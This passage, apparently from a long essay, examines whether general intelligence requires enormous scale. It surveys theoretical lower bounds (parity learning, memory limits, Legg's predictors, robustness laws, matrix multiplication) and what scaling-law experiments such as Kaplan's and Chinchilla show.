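| 10 | 1.7×10¹³ | 44 | about 10⁶ |
| 50 | 1.0×10²⁹ | 97 | about 10⁶ |
| unknown | 1.3×10³⁰ | 100 | about 10⁶ |

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to the bound. They used strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, subsets of two, three and four positions, 15 network designs and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, with a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. A small transformer also succeeded when the batches had at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best a statistical-query learner can do, though the power was higher for longer strings.

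In most of the runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. The experiments rule out a lucky random search as the explanation, because such a search is most likely to succeed at the very start, and none of a million runs succeeded early. Barak and colleagues found that, from the beginning, the gradient differs slightly between positions inside and outside the subset. For one type of network, they proved that the difference is about n to the power of −(k−1)/2. With n = 100 and k = 3 that is one hundredth, and detecting it requires averaging over at least about 10,000 examples. Training amplifies the difference step by step, but the error rate doesn't reflect this until near the end.

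In tests with 40 bits and a subset of three, training time fell as the networks got wider, but only up to a certain width.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) closed most of the remaining gap in theory. Its method uses only the direction of each parameter change, not its size, and ignores changes that are too small. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs about n^(k−1) examples, while Barak and colleagues had proved success with about n^(k+1). For n = 100 and k = 3, this reduces the number from about 10⁸ to about 10⁴. Each example counts as one query per parameter, so the total is about nᵏ queries, which matches the lower bound. The number of queries this kind of learner needs is therefore known quite precisely, and it comes from the method, since elimination needs about a million steps for any k when n = 100.

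*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) turns the same bound into one on the width of a network, the number of units in a layer. Below a certain effective width, the gradient is the same for different hidden subsets, so training can't use it to identify the right one. For subsets of more than two positions, a network that could easily represent the answer may still be too narrow to find it. Gwern had suggested that large networks might be easier to train even when the solution is small, and theorists have proved something similar in this case. The bound allows a learner to make up for less width with more precision and time, so it doesn't conflict with the success of some very narrow networks in Barak and colleagues' experiments.

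### A memory limit for every method

*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that no parity-learning algorithm, including elimination, can find the subset with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory unless it uses a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. This is a mathematical limit, stated in the form that an earlier section gave for claims about scale.

Learners can save memory by using more examples, but they need vastly more. Trying every subset takes little more than n bits, enough to hold the current guess, but uses exponentially many examples. Elimination takes n² bits if it stores every example in full. It needs only about n²/4 if, after processing j examples, it arranges them so that j of the columns follow a fixed pattern. It then stores only j × (n − j) bits, which is largest, at n²/4, when j is half of n. For n = 100, the limit is 400 bits and this version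 of elimination uses about 2,500.

The proof models a learner with M bits of memory as a machine with at most 2ᴹ states. In the simplest case, each state represents certain facts about the hidden subset. To reach a state that pins down much of the subset, the learner has to receive examples that fit those facts. It needs a number of them proportional to n, and each has an exponentially small chance of turning up. The chance of reaching any given state of this kind is therefore about 2 to the power of −cn², for some constant c. If there are far fewer than 2 to the power of cn² states, the learner will almost certainly reach none of them. The hardest part of the proof shows that storing information in some form other than a list of facts can't help enough to get around this limit.

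The theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as n grows. It proves that a learner with too little memory fails if it sees fewer than 2 to the power of αn examples, for some positive constant α that the theorem doesn't specify. If α were 0.01, that would be only two examples at n = 100, so the 400-bit figure illustrates the formula and is not a proven minimum for that case.

Raz also assumes that examples arrive in a stream and that the learner can't go back to one it hasn't stored. If the learner saves examples to a disk to reread them, the disk counts as memory. The known limits are much weaker when the learner can reread the input without it counting as memory.

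Even with these conditions, the limit applies to a transformer as much as to elimination. It also shows that a task can require a large amount of a resource for purely mathematical reasons. For strings of a million bits, n²/25 is about 5 gigabytes of memory, but the limit sets no comparable minimum on training compute. The next section covers other bounds of this kind that apply to all methods.

### A network that can imitate any efficient learner

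The claim that gradient descent can't learn large parities holds only for ordinary set-ups. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that for any problem an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, there is a network of moderate size, with suitable starting values, that reaches almost the same accuracy when gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. The network's builder doesn't have to know which function it will learn, and a single network can work for every problem that is learnable within a fixed limit on time and examples.

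The network's starting values make it carry out the steps of another algorithm, and the changes that gradient descent makes to its parameters serve as that algorithm's memory. For parities, that algorithm can be elimination. The network has to be carefully designed, and Abbe and Sandon note that there may be no obvious practical reason to use it instead of the algorithm it imitates.

The result depends on training with one example at a time, so that each update contains the details of a single example. They proved that when every update is instead an average over all possible examples, with a tiny amount of noise, no network of moderate size can learn a random parity in fewer than 2 to the power of n/10 steps, for large enough n. Microsoft AI's main training phase, which uses batches of 134 million tokens, is closer to averaging over all examples than to learning from single ones.

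A theorem about "gradient descent" has to specify the network, the starting values, the batch size and the noise. As Shoshani and Shamir note, a learner that always returns one particular function trivially learns that function, so any proof that a single function is hard to learn depends on which learners count as reasonable.

### When some labels are wrong

Elimination works only if every label is right. Adding two examples also combines their errors, so if each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 50 labels is correct only about 50.0007% of the time.

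For n = 100, the learner can get around this by drawing 100 examples at random, running elimination on them, testing the answer on other examples and starting again if it fails. All 100 labels are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, so the search takes roughly 4×10¹⁰ steps, which a laptop can manage. For n = 1,000, it would take about 6×10⁴⁵ attempts.

The best general method is still the one Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It takes a huge supply of examples and looks for pairs that agree on a whole block of positions, so that adding a pair together clears the block in one step and errors build up more slowly. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) gives both the number of examples and the running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n, which is only slightly better than exponential. For small subsets, *Constructive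 Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm has a running time that grows substantially more slowly than n to a power proportional to k.

Noise therefore removes most of the known advantage that other algorithms have over gradient descent. Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned small parities when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong, and that training time grew at roughly the same rate as for the best known algorithms for noisy parities. If those algorithms are close to the best possible, the task itself requires about that much computation, and gradient descent is a reasonable way to solve it.

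Nobody has proved that learning noisy parities is computationally hard for every method, though. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) describes this difficulty as an assumption that cryptographers have used since the early 1990s, and several encryption schemes depend on it. The proofs that link it to other hard problems don't rule out much faster algorithms at the noise levels used in cryptography. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) does prove another limit on memory that applies to every method. When each label is right with probability ½ + ε, any learner needs either on the order of n²/ε bits of memory or exponentially many examples.

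Garg and colleagues also describe a learner that needs only about n/ε² examples. It stores them all and tries every subset until one fits clearly more than half of the labels. This takes very little data but an exponential amount of computing, as AIXI does on a much larger scale. The examples contain enough information to identify the subset, and the obstacle is the computing needed to find it.

### What carries over to general intelligence

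Parity learning proves that a task can be easy even though a whole family of widely used learning methods finds it extremely hard. So evidence that transformers need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some level of ability doesn't by itself show that every method would need that much. Showing that would take something like Raz's theorem, which requires an exact task, a named resource and a rule about which data the learner may look at twice. People haven't agreed on an exact task for general intelligence.

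Most of the numbers for parities don't carry over to natural data such as images and sounds. The statistical-query argument needs uncorrelated targets, so that a nearly right guess scores no better than any other wrong guess. Abbe and Sandon (2018) think that natural data is not usually like this. Whether a photograph shows a certain object is correlated with whether the scene is outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network that starts from random values can learn the easiest of these clues first and improve from there. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect such tasks to be exponentially hard for gradient descent.

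Elimination works because learning a parity means solving linear equations, which people had studied for centuries. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has a structure that would allow a similar shortcut, or whether it is more like learning parities from noisy data, where decades of work have only slightly improved on brute-force search.

The limits on gradient descent also apply only to learning by adjusting parameters, and a trained model can learn in other ways. A language model that has read about elimination can write the program and run it on 100 examples in its prompt. The model was trained by gradient descent, yet it can solve a parity problem that gradient descent could not have solved directly. Its training may have taken enormous resources, but it produced many skills at once and doesn't have to be repeated for each new parity.

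Some parts of ordinary tasks may still resemble parities. Barak and colleagues raise the open question of whether some subtasks in language and programming require an exhaustive search through combinations. If they do, gradient descent would have to do that search during training. Another method might avoid it, depending on whether the subtask has a structure like that of clean parities.

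## Theorems that apply to every method

Raz's memory limit for parity learning holds for every possible learner, but it covers a single narrow task. Support for the any-method claim would have to come from a theorem that covers every method and also a broad range of tasks, and mathematicians have proved several that come closer to this. Anyone who wants to get from such a theorem to the claim that every general intelligence needs enormous scale has to add three premises:

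- General intelligence includes the tasks that the theorem covers.
- These tasks are numerous or complicated enough to make the theorem's minimum large.
- The minimum is enormous when measured in the resource that the claim names.

### Predicting every simple sequence

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked out how long a program must be to learn a wide range of sequences. His predictors are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, with no limit on computing time or on the number of bits it sees. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out.

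Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses the trick of outputting the opposite bit, which appeared earlier in connection with universal prediction, and keeps track of the length of the program:

1. Take any predictor p that can learn all of these sequences, written as briefly as possible.
2. Write a second program that runs p, outputs the opposite of its guess, adds that bit to p's input and repeats.
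3. Every guess that p makes about the resulting sequence is wrong, so p never learns it.
4. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity greater than n.
5. The second program consists of p and some fixed instructions. If those take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most the length of p plus c.
6. The length of p is therefore more than n − c.

The bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that learns every such sequence. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and relies on a stored count of those that go on producing output forever. No single program can compute this count for every n, and storing it takes about n bits.

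A learner can be far simpler than some of the sequences it learns. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. The theorem therefore applies only to a learner that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

The theorem also applies only to the length of the learner's program, not to what the learner stores as it reads. The 1.9 terabytes of parameters in MAI-Thinking-1 are the result of learning, so the theorem sets no minimum for them. It applies to the training program, which is tiny by comparison.

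General intelligence does not include Legg's class of tasks, because people can't do them. A cipher program of a few thousand bits can produce a sequence that nobody could predict by looking at it. The sequences that force a predictor to be long are also far outside anything that people deal with. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can write in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. The rest are practically impossible to compute. (The short predictor is hopelessly slow too. To guess the bit after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps, about 6×10⁶⁰ steps in all.)

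Legg notes that the proof still works if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. A predictor that has to learn every sequence an n-bit program can generate at T steps per bit must therefore be longer than about n bits or take more than about T steps per bit. This version rules out short predictors that are merely slow, but it still applies only to predictors with an ability that no person has.

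### Storing independent facts

A simpler argument sets a minimum for memory. Suppose a machine has to answer N questions, and each answer takes H bits and can't be worked out from the others. There are 2^(N×H) possible sets of answers, but a memory of M bits has only 2ᴹ possible states. If M is less than N × H, at least two sets of answers leave the memory in the same state, so the machine gives the same replies for both and gets at least one wrong in one of them. Storing N independent facts of H bits each therefore takes at least N × H bits, however the machine is built or trained.

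For example, a random 15-digit number contains about 50 bits, and a billion such numbers take 6.25 gigabytes to store. If the machine is allowed to get a tenth of them wrong, it still needs about nine tenths of that storage.

This time the tasks clearly belong to general intelligence, since a capable person has to know many things that don't follow from one another. The argument is weaker on how many such facts are needed and how much storage they require. Learning a billion facts at one per second would take 32 years without sleep, so hardly anybody can know that many facts of this kind. And 6.25 gigabytes fits on a phone and is about a three-hundredth of what MAI-Thinking-1 stores. If the machine can consult a database, most of the facts can be stored there instead.

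The counting argument is also the solid part of the memory objection to Yudkowsky's claim about the 286. But a learner that knows some geography can guess many facts about a city and has to store only the ones it would guess wrong, so it is unclear how much of a person's knowledge is independent in this sense.

### When accuracy requires memorising

The counting argument assumes that the machine has to store the facts. Many tasks only require it to classify new cases correctly, and a good general rule might let it do that without storing individual examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) works out when a general rule is not enough.

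He starts from the fact that data often has a long tail. Photographs of birds, for instance, show a few species in common poses very often and a huge number of other combinations rarely. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind in the training data. Some belong to kinds common enough to turn up again, and others to kinds so rare that they hardly matter, but the learner can't tell which from one example. If it also can't work out the labels of these single examples from the rest of the data, its best policy is to memorise them all. A learner that doesn't memorise them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

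Some experiments fit this account. A privacy technique can limit how much a classifier depends on any single training example, so it can't memorise individual labels. Feldman cites a classifier for photographs of house numbers that got 82.7% right when trained with this technique and 92.8% without it.

In Feldman's numerical example, though, the labels that the learner has to memorise take up only about 3.5 kilobytes, because there are about 8,500 of them and each has ten possible values.

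Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, any learner whose accuracy is close to the best possible must store on the order of n × d bits about its n training examples of d bits each, whatever algorithm it uses. In one such task, each example belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at certain positions, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster can't tell which bits are fixed, so to recognise later members it has to keep nearly all of them, including the irrelevant ones.

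With a million examples of a million bits each, the model needs about 125 gigabytes, ignoring constant factors. But with enough data the learner could find out which bits are fixed, and a model of about n·log(n/ε)·log d bits would then be enough, where ε is how far its error may exceed the best possible. If ε is 1%, that is about 66 megabytes, nearly two thousand times smaller, again ignoring constants. So the task needs the larger model only when data is scarce.

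The result also depends on what the learner knows at the start. If it already knew the exact distribution of the data, it could ignore its examples and write down the best classifier. Claims about training compute have the same loophole, discussed in an earlier section, because a program with finished parameters in its source code needs no training.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real language and images. The proofs assume that the clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification, though they expect weaker versions to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the case that memorization is necessary, but to problems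 in which only one training example is relevant.

These theorems also apply to learners that do nearly as well as possible with their data, whereas general intelligence requires only that a machine do about as well as a capable person. People forget most of the details of what they see, so a machine that trains on far more text than anyone could read might match them while falling well short of the best possible use of that text.

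### Parameters for a smooth fit

Of these results, the one in Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) sounds most like the claim that every method needs enormous scale. They suggest that the large size of deep learning models may be "a necessity rather than a weakness of the framework".

A model generally needs only about n parameters to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke proved that it needs about n × d to fit them smoothly, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Here d is the number of values that describe each point, such as the pixels of an image. Without smoothness, tiny alterations to an image can fool a classifier. More generally, if a model with p parameters fits the data, its steepness (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) must be at least about √(nd/p).

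The proof compares the chance that a single smooth function fits the data by luck with the number of functions a model can represent. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example. Under this condition, a smooth function with steepness L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to be likely to match the labels.

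The theorem has further conditions, and its conclusion can fail when they are not met. The labels must contain some random noise, and the model's training error must be below the noise level, which means that the model has partly memorised the noise. The law does not apply if training stops before that point. The parameters must also not be astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with such parameters can violate the law. They left the question open for two-layer networks, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes it up. Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry, which limits lucky fits much more strongly than the standard inequality for averages does, as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) looks for versions of the law that do not need it. Distillation improves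 the trade-off only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the large network's size, so it does not avoid the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the formula to real datasets, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Because the pixels are far from independent, Bubeck and Sellke assume that each image has between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, which gives a minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In an earlier experiment, networks trained to resist small alterations went from about 10% accuracy to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the formula gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times more than networks trained for this purpose had in 2021.

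The theorem guarantees a much smaller minimum. One version covers any finite set of functions, however the computer represents them, so it limits every method, including neural networks and all programs of up to a given number of bits. But its formula contains a factor of 1/10,000 and the square of a small number ε, which is how far the model's error falls below the noise. If ε is 0.1, each photograph has 2,000 effective dimensions, and the steepness and the isoperimetry constant are both 1, the guaranteed minimum for ImageNet is about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. The proof wasn't designed to give a sharp constant, and the true minimum may be far higher.

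It is also unclear whether general intelligence requires a smooth fit of this kind. MAI-Thinking-1 saw about 31 tokens per parameter in its main training phase, so it almost certainly doesn't reproduce the random part of its training text, and the law doesn't apply to it.

### Agents need a model of their world

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning predictions of what each action leads to. The agent's choices reveal these predictions. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and an experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, having the door open more than 30 times in the next 100 pulls or having it open at most 30 times. A competent agent picks the goal more likely to succeed. By changing the number 30 and watching when the agent switches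 goals, the experimenter can estimate the probability that the agent in effect assigns to the door opening. If the agent does well on enough goals of this kind, these estimates must be close to the true probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

Pursuing many different goals is part of general intelligence, so the theorem applies. But it gives no minimum size, because the size of a world model depends on the world. A perfect model of how chess pieces move fits on a page. Nobody knows how compact a model of the world people live in could be, at the level of detail they need. Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" is a guess about this, with no estimate of size. The 2025 paper suggests that researchers could derive limits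 on what agents can do from how hard world models are to learn.

### From stored bits to training compute

The table compares these results with the three premises.

| Result | Resource | Does general intelligence include the tasks? | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, all sequences up to complexity n | length of the learner's program | no; people can't do them | about n bits |
| Counting argument | stored information | yes | 6.25 gigabytes for a billion 50-bit facts |
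| Feldman | memorised labels | partly; it assumes near-optimal accuracy | 3.5 kilobytes in his example |
| Brown and colleagues | stored information | only with scarce data and near-optimal accuracy | 125 gigabytes for a million examples of a million bits, ignoring constants |
| Bubeck and Sellke | parameters | only if the fit must be smooth and include noise | speculatively 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ for ImageNet |
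| World models | stored information | yes | none given |

These theorems set a modest minimum, or none, for the tasks that are clearly part of general intelligence. The other problem is that they are all bounds on information, while people who say that AI needs scale usually mean training compute.

A limit on storage implies a limit on compute, because writing each bit takes at least one operation, but the implied limit is extremely weak. MAI-Thinking-1 stores about 1.5×10¹³ bits, and its main training phase took about 6×10²⁴ FLOP, or 400 billion operations per bit. Even a proof that every general intelligence must store as much as this model does would still allow a method that does the training with a 400-billionth of the compute. Proving a minimum of 10²⁵ operations this way would require showing that general intelligence needs more than a trillion terabytes of storage, far more than any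 existing model has.

A claim about memory does better. If general intelligence requires even ten million independent facts of 50 bits each, and the machine can't look them up, then any possible method needs at least 62 megabytes of memory, which is a small amount.

### Why such proofs are scarce

A proof that the shortest program able to pass some test of general intelligence is long would run into a barrier found by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express statements about programs, there is some length L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that the shortest program that outputs a particular string is longer than L, even though this is true of almost all strings much longer than L.

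To see why, suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms, the search procedure and the number L, which takes only about log L bits to write down. If L is large, the program is much shorter than L bits. But if it found such a proof, it would print a string that takes more than L bits to produce, which is a contradiction. So the program never finds such a proof.

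We can prove by counting that almost every list of a billion 50-bit facts needs about 6.25 gigabytes. But we can't prove this for any particular list, including the list of facts about our own world. A short program can print the digits of π, even though they look random. However irregular the world's facts seem, nobody can prove that no short program generates a large part of them.

Chaitin's barrier doesn't apply if the claim also limits running time, as the examples in an earlier section do. In principle, one can then run every program up to the permitted size for the permitted time and see whether any passes. But there are about 2^8,000,000 programs of up to a megabyte, so this gives no usable proof either.

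Legg also used this argument to show that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Such predictors exist, but if there were a proof for one, a very short program could produce that predictor by searching for the proof, which is impossible because the predictor has to be long. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Anyone who tried to refute the any-method claim by writing a compact program and proving it general by Legg's standard would therefore run into the same obstacle, though they could still test the program.

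Minimums for the number of operations are hard to prove for a different reason. The proof has to rule out every algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. For a long time, the best general results for natural problems were not much stronger than the observation that a program has to read its input. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first improvement for circuits made of simple logic gates, which the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams spotted in a paper by an OpenAI model. For the problem of deciding whether all n items in a list are different, the proven minimum grows as n times a power of log n, while all earlier minimums for such problems grew only in proportion to n. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked part of the proof and added a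 checked translation to circuits. Nobody has yet worked out the power, which could be tiny. Since log n is only about 30 for a billion items, the proven minimum for such a list may be barely above a billion operations.

Another result from the same month concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n × n table of numbers by adding up a huge number of products. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. This had been a central open problem since the late 1970s. But the proven minimum, e to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), is far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. For n = 100, and taking the constant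 to be 1, the minimum is about 2,100 steps, fewer than the 10,000 numbers in the table, while the best known method takes about 10³⁰. So even a theorem about every possible algorithm may leave the number of steps needed at any particular size almost completely unknown.

### Matrix multiplication

Researchers now have both a method for multiplying two n × n matrices and a matching minimum for the exponent, the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach as n grows. A 1969 method gave an exponent of 2.81, and many small improvements lowered the record to 2.37286 in a paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams and to about 2.371 by 2024. Nobody could prove that the exponent was above the obvious minimum of 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported on that hope, and also that the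 approach behind decades of improvements had reached its limit.

The limit turned out to apply only to the approach. In late September 2026, OpenAI published an upper bound below 2.258, and on 2 October a bound of 9/4, or 2.25, by a different method. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an independent proof that constructs the algorithm. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also constructs the algorithm. Three other researchers proved that this new kind of argument can't go below 9/4 either. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that this barrier, too, limits one method and not all algorithms. At the end of October, the true exponent could still have been anything from 2 to 2.25.

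OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication on 24 November with the paper *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. The paper proves that for every n from 2 upwards, any algorithm that multiplies two n × n matrices using arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, this is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer. The textbook method uses a trillion. Because the bound holds at every size and has a known constant, it gives a definite minimum for matrices that people actually multiply, unlike the bounds for lists and permanents.

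The proof works by contradiction. If a matrix multiplication algorithm beat 9/4, someone could use it to repeatedly compress networks that do a seemingly unrelated task, checking whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually be smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI had proved separately. The result about circuits that Zamir and Williams noticed comes from this minimum.

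In a post the next day, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he was less surprised by the value 9/4 than that there was any proof that the exponent is greater than 2. He had expected proving this to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

OpenAI's releases of 24 November also established the minimum number of operations needed for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Since 1965 the best known method had taken on the order of N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum for circuits that only form weighted sums is about N times the square root of log N. The earlier method was therefore close to the minimum, using about four and a half times as many operations for a million samples, before constants.

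These histories show the danger of inferring a minimum from a trend. Someone in 2021 would have been wrong to conclude that matrix multiplication needed an exponent near 2.37 because progress had stalled there, or that the exponent would reach 2 because the record had fallen for fifty years. Only a proof about every algorithm could establish the minimum, and this proof depended on an exact definition of the task. In the theorem's statement for the proof checker Lean, a program counts as multiplying matrices if each of its outputs equals the right entry of the product as a formula. To prove a minimum for general intelligence in the same way, mathematicians would first need an equally exact condition for when a program has it.

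## What scaling experiments show about each claim

General intelligence has no precise mathematical definition, so people who argue about how much scale it needs mostly cite experiments.

If a method m reaches some bar, such as a given loss or a pass mark in an exam, with s FLOP of training, then s is an upper bound on r(m). Since m is one of the possible methods, the most economical of them also needs at most s:

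min r(m′) ≤ r(m) ≤ s

Here the minimum is over every possible method m′, and r is the bar in question. A success that used more compute can't raise the left-hand side. Once one model has passed the exam after 10²⁴ FLOP, we learn nothing more about the minimum when a second model passes it after 10²⁶.

A failure supports a lower bound only for the method that failed. If m misses the bar with s FLOP, r(m) is probably above s, though m might have passed with better data or settings.

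### What halving the loss costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the curves that Gwern relied on. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They report loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A loss of 1.7 nats means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 18%.

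Loss fell as a power of each resource, as long as the other resources weren't limiting the model. The exponent was −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only 5%. The shape of the network mattered little. A network with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

With an exponent of −0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. With the −0.048 that Gwern used, it takes nearly two million times. A cruder fit in the same paper, with batch size held fixed, has an exponent of −0.057, which gives about 190,000. Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calls these curves "a proof of poor but predictable scaling".

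None of these figures accounts for the minimum loss that no model can get below, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must level off because of it. They guessed, very tentatively, that this might happen at about 1.7 nats per token. Their curve predicts a loss of about 1.76 for a run with GPT-3's compute. Half of that is 0.88, which no amount of compute could reach if the minimum is anywhere near 1.7. Gwern's extrapolation to 7×10²⁹ FLOP has the same problem, because it is based on halving GPT-3's loss.

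Ignoring the floor also makes past returns look worse than they were. Over one stretch of the curve, loss halved, from 6 to 3, while compute rose a millionfold. If the floor is 1.7, the part that training can remove fell from 4.3 to 1.3, a factor of more than three.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried two other designs. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, matched a transformer of the same size on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones. A transformer that reuses its parameters did slightly better than an ordinary one of the same size but used more compute per parameter. So even these three neural designs needed different numbers of parameters to reach the same loss, and their ranking depended on whether one counted parameters or compute.

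### The same compute, a quarter of the parameters

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the trend continued as compute grew by another factor of about 100. Developers then built larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

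| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2×10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0×10²³ FLOP |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6×10²³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10²³ FLOP |

Chinchilla beat the other three models on a wide range of tests. It had less than a seventh as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG and was trained with about two thirds as much compute.

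The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues gave every training run the same schedule. A training program normally makes smaller and smaller changes to the parameters as a run goes on, and the last, small changes matter for the final loss. Measuring the loss partway through a run therefore made short training look worse than it would have in a run planned to be short. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

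In 2021, the largest dense transformers had between 137 and 530 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that a model as good as Gopher needed at most 70 billion. Their model used no new architecture, but it trained on almost five times as much text as Gopher. The best size for Gopher's training compute remained uncertain, since one of their three ways of fitting the data put it at 40 billion.

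The Chinchilla optimum also accounts only for the cost of training. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and MAI-Thinking-1 on about 860 per active parameter. A model with fewer active parameters costs less to run, so a developer with many users has a reason to train a small model for longer.

When fresh text runs out, developers can train on tokens derived from existing data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats each of these tokens as equivalent to some amount of fresh text. That amount levels off, so extra compute helps less and less. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore depends on how much text a developer has.

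The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the relationship between compute and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It adds that scaling laws are empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range observed so far. This is good evidence about what transformers do with more resources, but each point on a scaling curve gives only an upper bound on the resources a task requires.

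### Reinforcement learning has ceilings that move

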